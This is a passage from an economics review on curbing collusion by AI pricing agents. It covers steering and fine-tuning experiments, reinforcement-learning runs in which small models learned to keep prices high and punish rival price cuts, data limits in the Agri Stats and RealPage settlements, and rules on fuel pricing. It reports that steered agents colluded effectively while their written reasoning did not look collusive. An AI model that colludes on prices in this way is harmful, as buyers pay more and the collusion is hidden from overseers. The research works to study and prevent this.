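| −50 | 1.494 ± 0.013 | 0.05 | 0.013 ± 0.042 |
| −35 | 1.506 ± 0.025 | 0.07 | 0.045 ± 0.073 |
| −15 | 1.529 ± 0.051 | 0.12 | 0.162 ± 0.154 |
| 0 | 1.669 ± 0.070 | 0.43 | 0.442 ± 0.136 |
| +15 | 1.675 ± 0.121 | 0.45 | 0.400 ± 0.221 |
| +35 | 1.738 ± 0.083 | 0.59 | 0.625 ± 0.111 |
| +50 | 1.766 ± 0.026 | 0.65 | 0.781 ± 0.044 |

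At −50, the price is within about 0.02 of the competitive level and the profit gain is close to zero. No compliance instruction achieved this with the same model. Most of the effect is already present at −15. Price and profit fall together, unlike under the ban, which produced a false success.

Strong steering in either direction also makes the runs more alike. With no steering, uneven prices keep the profit gain well below the 0.63 that a steady price of 1.669 would give. At +50, the agents come close to the 0.85 that a steady price would give. Steering at +50 therefore makes the model collude more effectively than explicitly telling it to collude, which produced a similar price of 1.782 but a profit gain of only 0.611. The agents' written reasoning looks no more collusive at +50 than at −50.

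These price histories also began near the competitive price, so the −50 result does not show whether steering would lower prices that were already high.

### Other markets and other models

For most of their tests in new settings, Riemer and colleagues report the correlation between steering strength and outcome across the seven strengths. In a three-seller market, the correlation with price was 0.92 when they steered all three sellers, 0.85 when they steered two, and 0.54 when they steered one, which could easily be chance. In a two-seller market, steering one seller gave 0.87. These correlations indicate that more steering tends to move the price in the right direction, but they don't measure how far it moves. A market could have a correlation of 0.9 while its price stayed far from the competitive level.

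The demand formula roughly shows what a firm risks by steering its agent when its rival does not. Suppose the steered seller charges 1.494 while the rival charges the untreated average of 1.669. The steered seller earns 30.3 per period and the rival earns 20.4. Each would have earned 29.5 if both had charged 1.669, so the steered seller is slightly better off as long as the rival keeps its price there. If the rival also cuts its price to 1.494, each earns 23.2. The firm gives up the collusive profit, but a rival that prices sensibly can't push the firm's profit much below the competitive level.

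The evidence on other price scales is weaker than the paper suggests. With a unit cost of 3.20 instead of 1, the correlation with price was 0.89 when both sellers were steered. With a unit cost of 10 it fell to 0.46, which is not statistically significant, although the correlation with profit was still 0.86. The paper also lists competitive prices of 3.69 and 10.49 for these two costs, but multiplying all money amounts by 3.2 and 10 should give 4.71 and 14.73. Either the market changed in some other way or the listed benchmarks are wrong. The correlations don't depend on these benchmarks, but any claim that steered agents priced competitively at those scales would depend on them.

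Riemer and colleagues reused the same 100 examples to compute a new vector for each of five Qwen-3 models. At −50, the 4B, 8B and 32B versions priced at 1.480, 1.508 and 1.486, all close to competitive. The 14B version had a profit gain of −0.001, but its price was 1.569. Two sellers who steadily charged that price would have a profit gain of 0.33, so the low profit gain suggests erratic pricing. The 1.7B version had the same problem, with a price of 1.575 and a profit gain of 0.010.

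### Fine-tuning on simple games

Models can be fine-tuned on games that don't involve prices. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequential prisoner's dilemma. One player chooses to cooperate or defect, and the other sees that choice before making its own. Each player does better individually by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o cooperated as first mover 97 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for human subjects, and its choices hardly changed when the payoffs did.

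The researchers trained two versions of the model, each on 400 worked examples with different payoffs. The "rational" version learned to maximise its own expected payoff. The "moral" version learned to give equal weight to its own payoff and to what it would earn if the other player made the same choice.

All three models then set prices in a two-seller market. When the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, all three priced above the competitive level. GPT-4o without fine-tuning priced highest, near the monopoly price, and the moral version priced lowest. When the prompt stressed competition, GPT-4o priced modestly above the competitive level, the rational version priced at that level, and the moral version priced well below it. Fine-tuning thus made the models less sensitive to wording, but a prompt could still push both fine-tuned versions above the competitive price.

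The moral version's low prices are odd, because its training objective points the other way. If "what if everyone did this?" covers only the sellers, the answer is that everyone should charge the monopoly price. In the standard test market, two sellers who followed the moral objective exactly would satisfy

$$p = 1 + \frac{0.25}{1 - 1.5s},$$

where $s$ is each seller's share of the potential buyers. The solution is about 1.71, more than halfway from the competitive to the monopoly price. The model may have picked up a general association between morality and generosity, and extended it to buyers. Whatever the reason, a developer can't read off how a fine-tuned model will price from the objective behind its examples.

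The rational version also learned a bad habit of always cooperating when it moved first, often against its own stated beliefs. In one game, those beliefs implied an expected payoff of 27.5 points for cooperating and about 50 for defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect the habit came from their choice of training examples, many of which had cooperation as the best first move. Pricing examples in which the right answer was usually to cut the price could similarly teach a model to cut even when it shouldn't.

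### Reinforcement learning and the punishment of price cuts

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small models by having them play the standard pricing game. Most runs used Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The training method compares eight parallel sessions and raises the probability of prices that earned more than the group's average. In some runs, the reward for a price included both current and later profits, with a discount factor of 0.9, while in others it included only the current period's profit.

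The training rival also varied. It could be a copy of the model, a tit-for-tat seller that charged the model's price from the previous period, or a "cheater" that charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10 to 25 percent in about half the periods. A costly price war would stop the cheating for ten periods.

To test whether a trained model punished price cuts, Tran and Yu paired it with a copy of itself and duplicated the running market. In the duplicate, they forced one seller to cut its price by 10 percent for one period, then compared the other seller's next price with its price in the original market. They expressed the response as a fraction of the cut, so 1 means the seller matched the cut in full. Near the competitive price, a seller that only maximises current profit lowers its price by about 0.4 of the cut, so only a larger response counts as punishment.

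The first run of each design gave these results:

| Training rival | Credit for later profits | Price index with own copy | Response to a 10% cut | Price index, money amounts ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 13.12 | 0.00 | 5.08 |
| Own copy | Yes | 0.06 | 0.00 | −0.94 |
| Own copy | No | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.93 |
| Tit-for-tat | Yes | 1.17 | 0.00 | 1.17 |
| Tit-for-tat | No | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.94 |
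| Cheater | Yes | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Cheater | No | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.94 |

The untrained model priced incompetently, charging so far above the monopoly level that it earned 13 percent of the competitive profit, without responding to its rival. Training against a copy of itself brought its price close to the competitive level even when later profits counted, because the copy neither cut its price systematically nor rewarded restraint.

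Training against a tit-for-tat rival, which matched every price cut, taught the model to keep its price high. Two copies of the trained model both charged 2.00, twice the unit cost, and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. Neither copy would have punished the other for cutting its price. A 10 percent cut would have earned a seller extra profit equal to 39 percent of one period's competitive profit, but neither tried one.

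Training against the cheater did teach the model to punish price cuts. It learned to match its rival's last price, because matching a cut immediately raised its profit. When the model played against its own copy, this habit made a 10 percent cut unprofitable in four of nine runs, though only narrowly in two of them. Cuts of up to 5 percent were still profitable. Nobody had intended to train the model to enforce a cartel, and an observer who saw only prices could not have distinguished this pair from the one trained against tit-for-tat.

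It is still unknown whether training can remove punishment, because the untrained model didn't punish. In the closest test, one model that had learned to match price cuts trained against a copy of itself for another 50 rounds. The matching then lasted less time, and a 10 percent cut became slightly profitable, but both copies still charged 2.00. All the parallel sessions were posting the same prices, so the training method had no price differences to compare.

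A model that never tries a lower price can't learn that a lower price would do better, which is a serious obstacle to training high prices away. Tran and Yu ran into the same problem with a behavior that helps keep prices high, punishing a cheater with a price war. Their models tried the price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities and never adopted it. When they replaced one answer in ten with a price war and gave the model credit for it, the model learned to use it in all four runs. Forcing some competitive prices into training might work in the same way, although in three of those runs the model used the price war mostly in situations like the ones where it had been forced.

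These models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently before such training. Without extra training, GPT-5.2 fully matched a 10 percent price cut, though it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. No one has tried to train it to stop matching price cuts.

### Choosing a training target

Short-run profit is the training objective with the best evidence. In the table above, the model trained on current profit alone ended within 0.05 of the competitive index whichever rival it had faced. When Keppo and colleagues instead prompted GPT-5-mini to price short-sightedly, it set prices close to cost. Training on current profit corrects that mistake because prices near cost earn almost nothing and so score poorly.

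To train a model toward this target, developers need to know each period's profit but not the competitive price. However, Tran and Yu's runs took about 100,000 periods, or more than 270 years of daily prices, so developers have to train in a simulator and guess at demand.

A wrong guess about the competitive price can raise prices without any collusion. Suppose a model learns to charge 1.47 in the standard market and then moves to one where buyers switch more readily (a differentiation of 0.1 instead of 0.25). The competitive price there is 1.20 and the monopoly price about 1.87, so if the model still charges 1.47, its price index is 0.41. A model can also charge too little. Tran and Yu's smallest model had learned to add about 0.50 to its cost, and it kept doing so when they multiplied money amounts by ten, which raised the competitive markup to 4.73. Its profits fell to about a ninth of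 the competitive level. The 1.7B model adjusted its markup much better. Training on many simulated markets with different costs, currencies and buyers is the obvious precaution, but these experiments didn't test it.

An agent trained on one period's profit would also ignore some legitimate reasons to think ahead. For example, a shop may charge less today to win regular customers or clear old stock.

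A developer could instead score the model by its distance from the competitive price. This is precise in a simulator, but it requires the full demand formula and every seller's costs. It can also push a firm to give up profit that has nothing to do with collusion. Against a rival charging 1.925, for example, a seller earns 36.8 at the competitive price of 1.473 but 41.2 at its most profitable price, 1.66. Scoring the model by its distance from the best reply to the rival's current price would avoid this loss, and would still lead to the competitive price if every seller did it. However, it requires the same information about demand.

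Training could also target the punishment of price cuts. The developer could run Tran and Yu's test during training and subtract points whenever the model responds to a rival's price cut more strongly than a profit-maximising seller would. That threshold depends on demand, the current price and the size of the cut. Penalising every response would teach the model to ignore ordinary competition.

Even a perfect version might leave prices high, as it would have with the pair trained against tit-for-tat. It could also leave the firm unable to respond when a rival undercuts it, which would give the firm good reason to reject the agent. If an agent holds its price at 2.00 and never reacts, a rival can charge about 1.69 and earn 43.7, while the agent's own profit falls from 33.3 to 18.2, below the competitive level.

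Another proposal is to train models on sanction feedback by subtracting fines from the training score, so that a model learns to avoid whatever triggers them. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues enforced sanctions while the market was running, which changed the agents' incentives but not their weights. None of these studies tested training on fines with pricing agents, but the tit-for-tat result gives some reason for optimism, because that model kept avoiding price cuts even with a partner that would not have punished them. A model trained under fines might likewise keep its prices down after the fines stop.

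The timing of the fines would matter. If a fine arrives several periods after the offence, the model can connect the two only if training credits each price with later profits, and that kind of credit led to high prices against tit-for-tat. Charging the fine in the same period avoids this problem. The fine also has to vary across the prices the model tries, because the model learns nothing from a fine that is the same in all eight sessions.

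### Side effects and reversal

A treated model must still be able to set prices competently. Riemer and colleagues warn that simple steering at the wrong strength can damage a model's general competence, and point to newer methods that correct only the activations that have strayed. The single-seller test would reveal such damage. If a treated agent stays near 1.49 without a rival, it has only learned to set low prices, whether or not it faces competition. Riemer and colleagues ran single-seller tests with different prompts but not with the steering vector.

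The test is worth repeating for every version of a model. When Garra looked for a cheap substitute for GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 failed the test, but its successor, V3.1, passed.

The firm deploying the model may also want to undo the steering or retraining. A firm that runs the model itself can easily remove a steering vector, and reversing the vector's sign produced the most profitable collusion in the study. Riemer and colleagues think retraining might last longer, though it would require more data and computing and give less assurance that the model's other abilities are unaffected. Yet Lu and colleagues needed only 400 examples and OpenAI's ordinary fine-tuning service to change how GPT-4o priced, and a firm could presumably use the same service to change it back.

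Changing a model's prices may not require retraining. Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompts of 19 trained versions of Qwen3-0.6B, most of which otherwise charged about 2.00. Sixteen opened at exactly 1.34 in nearly every session, and twelve of those then held that price almost throughout. When Tran and Yu gave one of the models a reference price of 1.70 instead, it opened at 1.70.

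## Restricting what agents see of rivals' prices

An alternative to changing the agent through compliance instructions or training is to limit the data it sees about rivals' prices. A seller can punish a price cut only if it notices the cut, so hiding, delaying or blurring this data should make price cuts safer and high prices harder to sustain.

The theory behind restricting price information is decades old, and US antitrust settlements already limit the data that competitors share. The evidence on language models is thin, with only one direct test, in which researchers hid one seller's prices from the other. Prices fell by about the same amount with both models tested, but ended near the competitive level with one and far above it with the other.

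### What happens when a price cut may go unnoticed

Monitoring is imperfect when sellers have incomplete or noisy information about what their rivals did. In the classic model, published by Edward Green and Robert Porter in 1984, sellers choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which also moves with random demand. A low price might mean that somebody cheated by producing more than agreed, or that few people were buying. If sellers excused every low price, cheating would be profitable, so they have to start a price war whenever the price falls far enough. Price wars therefore break out from time to time even though nobody has cheated.

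Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti then worked out, in papers of 1986 and 1990, the best arrangements that such sellers could sustain. Keppo and colleagues build on that work in a simpler model, where a rival notices a price cut with probability $\rho$, which they call monitoring precision. If the rival notices, both sellers charge the competitive price for ever after. If it doesn't, they carry on at the high price. With the profits from the standard test market, holding the monopoly price requires a patience of

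$$\delta \geq \frac{41.2-33.75}{(41.2-33.75)+\rho\,(33.75-22.3)}.$$

When the rival notices every cut, the threshold is the familiar 0.39. It rises towards 1 as $\rho$ falls towards zero, and in the limit no seller is patient enough to meet it.

The $\rho$ in a seller's threshold is its rival's, so hiding rivals' prices from one firm's agent mainly makes it easier for those rivals to cut their prices. If seller 2 cannot see seller 1's prices, seller 1 can cut its price without consequences, but it will still catch a cut by seller 2.

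Keppo and colleagues assume that there are no false alarms. Green and Porter's sellers do suffer them, and blurred data would produce them too. If a price war also starts by mistake with probability $\phi$ in each period, the same reasoning gives

$$\delta \geq \frac{7.45}{7.45\,(1-\phi)+11.45\,(\rho-\phi)},$$

where 7.45 is the one-period gain from cheating and 11.45 is the profit per period that a price war destroys.

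| Chance that the rival notices a cut | Patience needed, no false alarms | Patience needed, false alarms in 10% of periods |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.87 | impossible |

In the last row, an alarm is as likely when every seller has kept its price high as when one has cut it, so sellers can't use alarms to detect cuts. False alarms also help buyers where collusion survives, because they interrupt it. If the chance of a false alarm is 10 percent per period, high prices last ten periods on average before one ends them, although real sellers would probably forgive each other eventually and raise prices again.

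### How long a delay would have to be

Delay works differently, because the rival always finds out in the end. Suppose a cut goes unanswered for $L$ periods. The seller that cuts earns 41.2 in each of them and 22.3 afterwards, so holding the monopoly price is worthwhile only if

$$\delta^{L} \geq 0.39.$$

$L=1$ means a response in the next period. The patience needed is about 0.83 for a delay of 5 periods, 0.91 for 10 and 0.97 for 30.

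Those figures are less demanding than they look, because a period can be very short. For a seller that reprices hourly, 30 periods is little more than a day, and no solvent firm discounts tomorrow's profit by 61 percent. A firm that values money a year away at 10 percent less than money today has an hourly patience of about 0.99999. For two such firms, a price cut would have to go unanswered for about nine years to make the monopoly price unsustainable. That delay is the same however often the firms reprice, so a rule that delayed data by a number of pricing periods would have almost no effect on fast sellers.

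Firms may be less patient than interest rates suggest, because a product can be discontinued or a new competitor can arrive. If a rivalry over a product has a constant chance of ending and lasts six weeks on average, a delay of about five and a half weeks is enough. As a rule of thumb, the delay has to be nearly as long as the sellers expect to keep competing. That could be practical for concert tickets or fashion, but it is unworkable for petrol.

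A pricing agent's patience also depends on what its owner wrote in the prompt. Keppo and colleagues told their patient agents to use a discount factor of 0.95 per period. If an agent that sets prices hourly took that number literally, it would value profit a day away at less than a third of profit now, and a 19-hour delay in seeing rivals' prices would be enough to rule out the monopoly price. The owner could undo this by raising the discount factor in the prompt.

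Even then, the delay would rule out only the highest prices, because sellers need less patience to sustain lower shared prices, and the patience required approaches zero near the competitive price. With a patience of 0.95 and a delay of 30 periods, two sellers could still sustain a price of up to about 1.75, which corresponds to a price index of 0.61 and a profit gain of 0.82. Longer delays lower this maximum further, but no finite delay lowers it to the competitive price of 1.473.

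### Blinding one of two agents

Keppo and colleagues tested the idea on the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. One agent saw its rival's past prices as well as its own prices, sales and profits. The other saw only its own record. Both had a patience of 0.95.

| Model | Runs per condition | Price, both see | Price, one sees | Above competitive, both see | Above competitive, one sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
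| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 10 | 1.801 | 1.576 | 22% | 7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5 | 2.312 | 2.087 | 57% | 42% |

For the DeepSeek model, the price index fell from 0.73 to 0.23, and the ten runs varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.007.

In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the blind agent chose 1.60 at the start, noted that it had no data on its rival, and kept its price there out of caution. The informed agent tried 1.65 in round 7, but the blind agent could not see the increase and did not follow it. In round 41 the informed agent tested 1.55, saw over the following rounds that its rival stayed at 1.60, and settled on 1.55.

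This fits the model in one respect, because the informed seller is the one that undercut. But the blind agent's failure to follow the price increase seems to have mattered at least as much as any weakening of deterrence. Agents use visible prices to prompt each other to charge more as well as to detect undercutting, and a blind agent cannot respond to a rival's increase. Bichler and colleagues saw such prompting succeed when language models set high prices as anchors and rivals following simple undercutting rules raised theirs in response.

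Calculations from the demand formula also make it unclear what keeps the remaining 7 percent in place. In that run, the informed agent, pricing at 1.55, earned about 27.7 per period, within 0.1 of the most it could earn against a rival at 1.60. The blind agent, pricing at 1.60, earned about 24.8 and could have earned about 25.6 by cutting its price to 1.51. It could have discovered this by experimenting a few times with its own price, without seeing its rival's. Its high price looks like a failure to explore, which hiding more data would not fix.

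GPT-5-mini's price fell by almost the same amount, 0.225, but from a much higher starting point, and it stayed above the monopoly price of 1.925. The restriction probably raised the sellers' profits, because two sellers each earn about 31.8 at a steady price of 2.087 but only about 23.9 at 2.312. Buyers gained too, but a regulator aiming for competition would have ended up with a profit gain of about 0.83. The model predicts that sellers cannot sustain any price above 1.473 when one of them cannot see its rival's prices at all, so something other than the threat of punishment kept these prices high.

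In both tests, only one seller was blind to its rival's prices. No published experiment appears to have hidden prices from both language-model sellers, or to have delayed the data by a set number of periods, although a rule for a whole industry would do one or the other. The result for one blind seller may not hold when both are blind, because it relied on an informed agent that could see the blind seller's fixed price and undercut it. Two blind agents might each pick a cautious price of 1.60 and stay there. Their prices might also drift down, since neither agent could see and match the other's increases.

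The closest evidence on blurring comes from Bichler and colleagues, and it does not support hiding prices. Some of their set-ups led to prices near the monopoly level, while others led to the competitive price when both sellers used the same set-up. In the competitive set-ups, agents saw the rival's price but got a summary of past prices instead of the full history. Bichler and colleagues suggest that this combination made it harder for agents to coordinate on high prices. If so, having a long record of who charged what may matter more than seeing the current price. The set-ups also differed in other ways, so this is still a guess, which an experiment could test by varying one feature at a time.

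Fish and colleagues found that high prices survive when demand is noisy, but their agents saw every price after every period. The finding therefore doesn't show whether high prices would survive in Green and Porter's kind of market, where sellers have to infer a rival's price cut from demand and noise can hide it.

### High prices without any view of the rival

Researchers have studied the same question for longer in Q-learning, the trial-and-error algorithm that Calvano and colleagues used. Two findings from that research concern hiding prices, and both are discouraging.

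In 2021 Calvano and colleagues tested Q-learning algorithms in a market with imperfect monitoring, adapted from Green and Porter's, where firms have only noisy information about their rivals. According to Fish and colleagues' summary, the algorithms again learned, given enough time, to keep prices high with punishments that faded over several periods.

The second is that Q-learning can reach high prices without any ability to punish price cuts. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes simulations by John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes in which the algorithms keep no record of past prices, their own or their rival's, so they cannot detect a cut and respond to it. Prices still ended up high. Asker and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm updating its estimate only for the price it has just charged. If it charges a low price while its rival's price is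 also low, it earns a poor profit, lowers its estimate for that price, and may not charge it again for a long time.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that algorithms end up pricing competitively if they also update their estimates for prices they did not charge, by working out what those prices would have earned. That calculation requires knowing what the rival charged. A regulator that hid rivals' prices from this kind of algorithm would therefore remove information that helps keep its prices competitive.

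*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes a related case in which two identical algorithms with no randomness always try the same prices at the same time, so neither ever observes the result of undercutting the other. Hiding rivals' prices would not change their behavior. The paper notes that high prices without threats had previously appeared mostly in algorithms that were poor choices for a seller anyway, for instance because they explored too little.

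Language models don't learn by updating a table of estimates, as Q-learning agents do, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning for pricing. But the blind agent that stayed at 1.60 made a similar mistake, as did the Tran and Yu models that held a price of 2.00 without ever punishing a price cut. If prices are high because agents fail to try lower ones, the agents need better information about the profits they are missing.

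### What a seller can still find out

A seller that can't see its rival's price can still detect a price cut from its own sales. Suppose two sellers both charge 1.925 and one cuts to 1.66. The other's sales fall from 36.5 units to 21.7, or 41 percent, in one period. Demand in the standard test market has no random component, so a seller that hasn't changed its own price can attribute the drop to its only rival. Keppo and colleagues' blind agent therefore had most of the information it was supposed to lack, but it either didn't make this inference or didn't act on it. A more capable model might infer the price cut and respond to it.

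Randomness in real demand would help hide price cuts, mainly small ones. If each of the 100 potential buyers decides independently, a seller charging 1.925 should expect its sales to vary by about 5 units either way from one period to the next. It would notice a loss of 15 units at once. A rival's cut from 1.60 to 1.55 reduces a seller's sales by only about 4 units, so the seller would need around six periods of sales data to be fairly sure of it. Hiding prices therefore delays detection only briefly, by about six hours for this small cut if sellers reprice every hour.

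In many markets, anyone can read rivals' prices on a website or a petrol station's sign. A rule could forbid firms from giving those prices to their agents, but enforcing it would require checking the agent's inputs at every firm. A manager could still get around the rule by looking at a competitor's website and then adjusting the prompt.

Hiding posted prices from sellers would also hide them from buyers, which could do more harm than the collusion. Competition depends on buyers who notice a better offer and switch. If secrecy made comparison so difficult that the differentiation parameter in the standard test market rose from 0.25 to 0.5, the competitive price would rise from 1.47 to 1.80, the same price the fully informed DeepSeek agents reached by colluding.

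Firms also have little reason to accept the restriction. A firm that hides rivals' prices only from its own agent is in the position of the seller that charged 1.60 and earned 24.8 per period, while its rival charged 1.55 and earned 27.7. Keppo and colleagues observe that such differences in data already arise naturally. The market-research firm NielsenIQ, for example, sells detailed price data to premium clients and broad averages to others. Keppo and colleagues suggest that these differences may act as a barrier to collusion, but both sellers have a reason to remove it. When both had full information, each charged 1.801 and earned about 32.7, so even the better-informed firm would gain by sharing its data.

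### Data limits in US antitrust settlements

Antitrust authorities have concentrated on non-public information, which can be restricted without taking anything away from buyers. The US government's case against Agri Stats offers some evidence of what such a restriction can achieve. The company collected data from meat processors and sent it back to them in detailed reports, which let each processor compare its price for a given cut of meat with its competitors' prices. Agri Stats refused to sell the reports to supermarkets or restaurants.

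According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), the government's economic expert, Marc Rysman, found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that Agri Stats's reports marked as low as to lower one marked as high. When Agri Stats stopped reporting on pork and turkey, pork prices fell by up to 14.7 percent and turkey prices by up to 13.6 percent, after accounting for other influences. These estimates come from an expert for one side in a lawsuit. Agri Stats stopped reporting because of private antitrust suits, and being sued may itself have made processors price more carefully.

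The government's proposed settlement of May 2026 ends the sales reports. Other information sent to competing processors must be at least 45 days old on average, compared with 6 to 13 days for the weekly reports. By the calculation above, 45 days is far too short to make collusion irrational for companies that expect to compete for decades, so the ban on price reports matters much more than the delay. Agri Stats must also offer most of its remaining reports to any interested purchaser, which gives buyers the same information as sellers instead of hiding it from everyone.

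The better-known case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to apartment landlords. In August 2024 the US government and a group of states sued it, alleging that competing landlords had used the software to pool confidential data and align their rents. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets different limits for running the software and for training its models.

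| Use of other owners' nonpublic data | Rule |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | Banned, with two exceptions |
| Training a model | Only data at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Training on rental prices | Only for the model that predicts whether a tenant will renew after the landlord has approved an offer |
| Geographic detail in training | No finer than a state for the three existing models, and no finer than the whole country for new ones |
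| Showing it to landlords in the software | Banned even if the data are old, averaged or anonymous, apart from some older surveys |
| New surveys of landlords for pricing | Banned |

Nonpublic data here include signed rents, discounts, occupancy, applications and the settings a landlord chose in the software. Under one exception, if a building has less than two years of its own records and its owner has no comparable property, the software may use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. The other allows limited use of survey data collected before the end of September 2024.

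The age limit is based on how long leases usually last. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that 12 months is the most common term and that only about 7 percent of leases run longer. Data aged 16 months therefore contain almost no rent that anyone is still paying, and the judgment treats them as free of active leases. The same reasoning would give a much shorter limit for groceries and a longer one for industrial supply contracts, and the department says the right terms depend on the industry.

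A language-model pricing agent has the same two stages. Using the price history in its prompt corresponds to running the software, and any fine-tuning corresponds to training. A firm that applied the RealPage terms to such an agent would keep competitors' confidential figures out of the prompt and fine-tune on them only if they were old.

The RealPage judgment allows the use of public data, including advertised rents, discounts, vacancies and even what a landlord tells someone plausibly posing as a prospective renter. Keppo and colleagues present their experiment as support for the theory behind the RealPage case, but they hid the rival's past prices, which are public in many markets. In the standard test market, agents collude using only each other's prices and their own sales. If those prices were public, the RealPage terms would remove nothing from the agents' prompts.

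A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, and according to WSOC-TV, North Carolina's own case continues. RealPage has argued that the federal deal leaves the states with nothing to sue over, and the states have asked the court to reject that argument (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). Separately, a court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters, Strupp (2026) reported in November in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

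Before the settlement was approved, the American Antitrust Institute questioned in *AAI Files Comments with DOJ on Proposed RealPage Settlement* whether the terms would stop RealPage from managing a cartel by algorithm. The concern is reasonable because competing landlords can still get recommendations from the same software, which can still read every advertised rent in the city.

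## Limits on price changes, price caps and vetoes

Another group of remedies regulates the price itself rather than what sellers know. Some limit when or how far a seller may change its price. Others place a check between the agent and the market to record, send back or block suspicious prices.

Most evidence on the first kind of rule comes from petrol stations, where human managers or conventional software set the prices. The second kind has been tested directly on language models once.

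### What a locked price changes

If every seller must hold each price for a fixed time, a seller that undercuts its rival keeps the extra customers until the rival can next change its price. If both reprice at the same moments, this rule works like a delay of the same length in seeing rivals' prices. It also has the same weakness, which is that the hold would have to last years to work on firms that care about next year's profit.

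Limiting the size of each price change hinders collusion somewhat more. Suppose sellers in the standard test market can move their prices by at most 0.05 per period. A seller that undercuts the monopoly price of 1.925 can at first cut only to 1.875, but its rival can only follow one step behind, so the first seller stays cheaper throughout the roughly nine periods it takes to reach the competitive price. By this calculation, the patience needed to sustain the monopoly price rises from 0.39 to about 0.70, a level that a firm repricing every day would still easily meet.

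A lock can backfire because it also binds a seller that raises its price. Two sellers at the competitive price would both gain by raising their prices together, but whoever goes first loses customers. A seller that raises its price alone to 1.925 while its rival stays at 1.473 earns 11.8 in that period instead of 22.3. The rival might reasonably doubt that the leader will keep its price high. If the leader cannot lower its price again, the rival can safely follow at its next turn, and one period with both at the monopoly price then makes up the leader's loss.

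Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole analysed this kind of commitment in 1988. In their model, two sellers of an identical product take turns to set a price, so each price stands while the rival makes its next move, and each seller reacts only to the price the other currently posts. If they chose once, at the same time, competition would push the price down to cost. With turns, two patterns can last:

- Both sellers stay at one high price, because each expects a cut to start a price war and an increase to go unmatched.
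- They undercut each other in small steps until little margin is left, wait to see who gives in first, and jump back up. Economists call this an Edgeworth cycle.

When sellers are patient, profits stay above the competitive level whether prices are fixed or move in cycles. In a 2021 paper, Timo Klein put Q-learning algorithms into the same market, where sellers take turns setting prices, and they also reached either fixed high prices or profitable cycles.

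### Sellers that reprice at different speeds

When only one seller is slow, prices can rise without any collusion. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay, in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), tracked allergy drug prices at five large online retailers. Some repriced every hour, others once a day or once a week, and the slower ones charged more. A slow seller knows that a low price will gain it few customers, because its fast rival will match or undercut it, and that a high price will encourage the rival to charge more as well.

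The demand formula shows how large this effect could be. If one seller posts a price and holds it while the other picks its most profitable reply, the slow seller does best at 1.64 and the fast one replies with 1.54. The price index is then 0.26, even though neither seller punishes the other or looks beyond the current period. The slow seller earns 23.7 and the fast one 29.4, while each would earn 22.3 at equal speed, so neither has a reason to ask for equal speeds. Brown and MacKay estimated that differences in speed raised prices in the market they studied by about 5 percent.

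In a 2022 law review article, MacKay and Samuel Weinstein argued that antitrust law cannot address this situation because nobody is colluding. They said regulators should act on the algorithms directly, for instance by limiting how often firms may reprice or by stopping their software from reacting to rivals' prices.

Equal repricing speed would remove the slow seller's commitment, but it would not lower the high prices that language models reach in the standard test market, where both sellers already reprice at the same time.

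### What happened at petrol stations

Western Australia has the strictest version of such a rule. Since 2001, petrol stations there have had to announce the next day's price in advance and hold it for 24 hours, so prices are locked for the day and all stations change them equally often. In 2007 the Australian competition authority found that Perth's petrol prices, relative to those in the eastern cities, were about 1.9 cents a litre lower after the rule than before it. Supermarkets also entered Perth's petrol market during those years, so the rule may not explain the whole drop.

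The gain was not secure either. David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos, in *Learning to Coordinate* (2019), studied 15 years of station-level prices from Perth. Over about three years, the dominant companies used price leadership and experiments to establish a weekly cycle in which prices jumped on a fixed day, and retail margins rose. The rule may have helped them, because everyone could see a leader's increase and the leader could not withdraw it for a day.

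Since 2009, Austria has allowed fuel stations to raise prices only once a day, and since 2011 only at noon. They can cut prices at any time. *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (Denter, 2026) summarises several studies of the rule, with conflicting results. Becker, Pfeifer and Schweikert compared Austria with a weighted mix of other places and found lower prices in Austria, especially for petrol. Haucap and Müller tested the rule in a laboratory market and found that it tended to raise prices and profits.

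VOL.AT's *Austria Extends Fuel Price Regulation Until 2028* quotes Austria's economics minister crediting the rule, among other things, for fuel prices below the eurozone average, but taxes also differ between eurozone countries. For four weeks in spring 2026 the limit was tighter, allowing increases only on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, according to Statement's *Austria Lifts Temporary Restrictions on Fuel Prices* (2026).

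Germany copied the noon rule on 1 April 2026, after the Iran war had driven up oil prices. Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, used prices from about 15,000 stations for the two weeks on either side of that date. They subtracted taxes and wholesale costs to get margins, then looked for a break when the rule began. Petrol margins rose by about 6 cents a litre. The increase peaked at about 8 cents in the first week and then settled slightly below 6. Diesel margins rose by an estimated 2 to 3 cents, but they had swung so widely before the rule that this increase could be noise.

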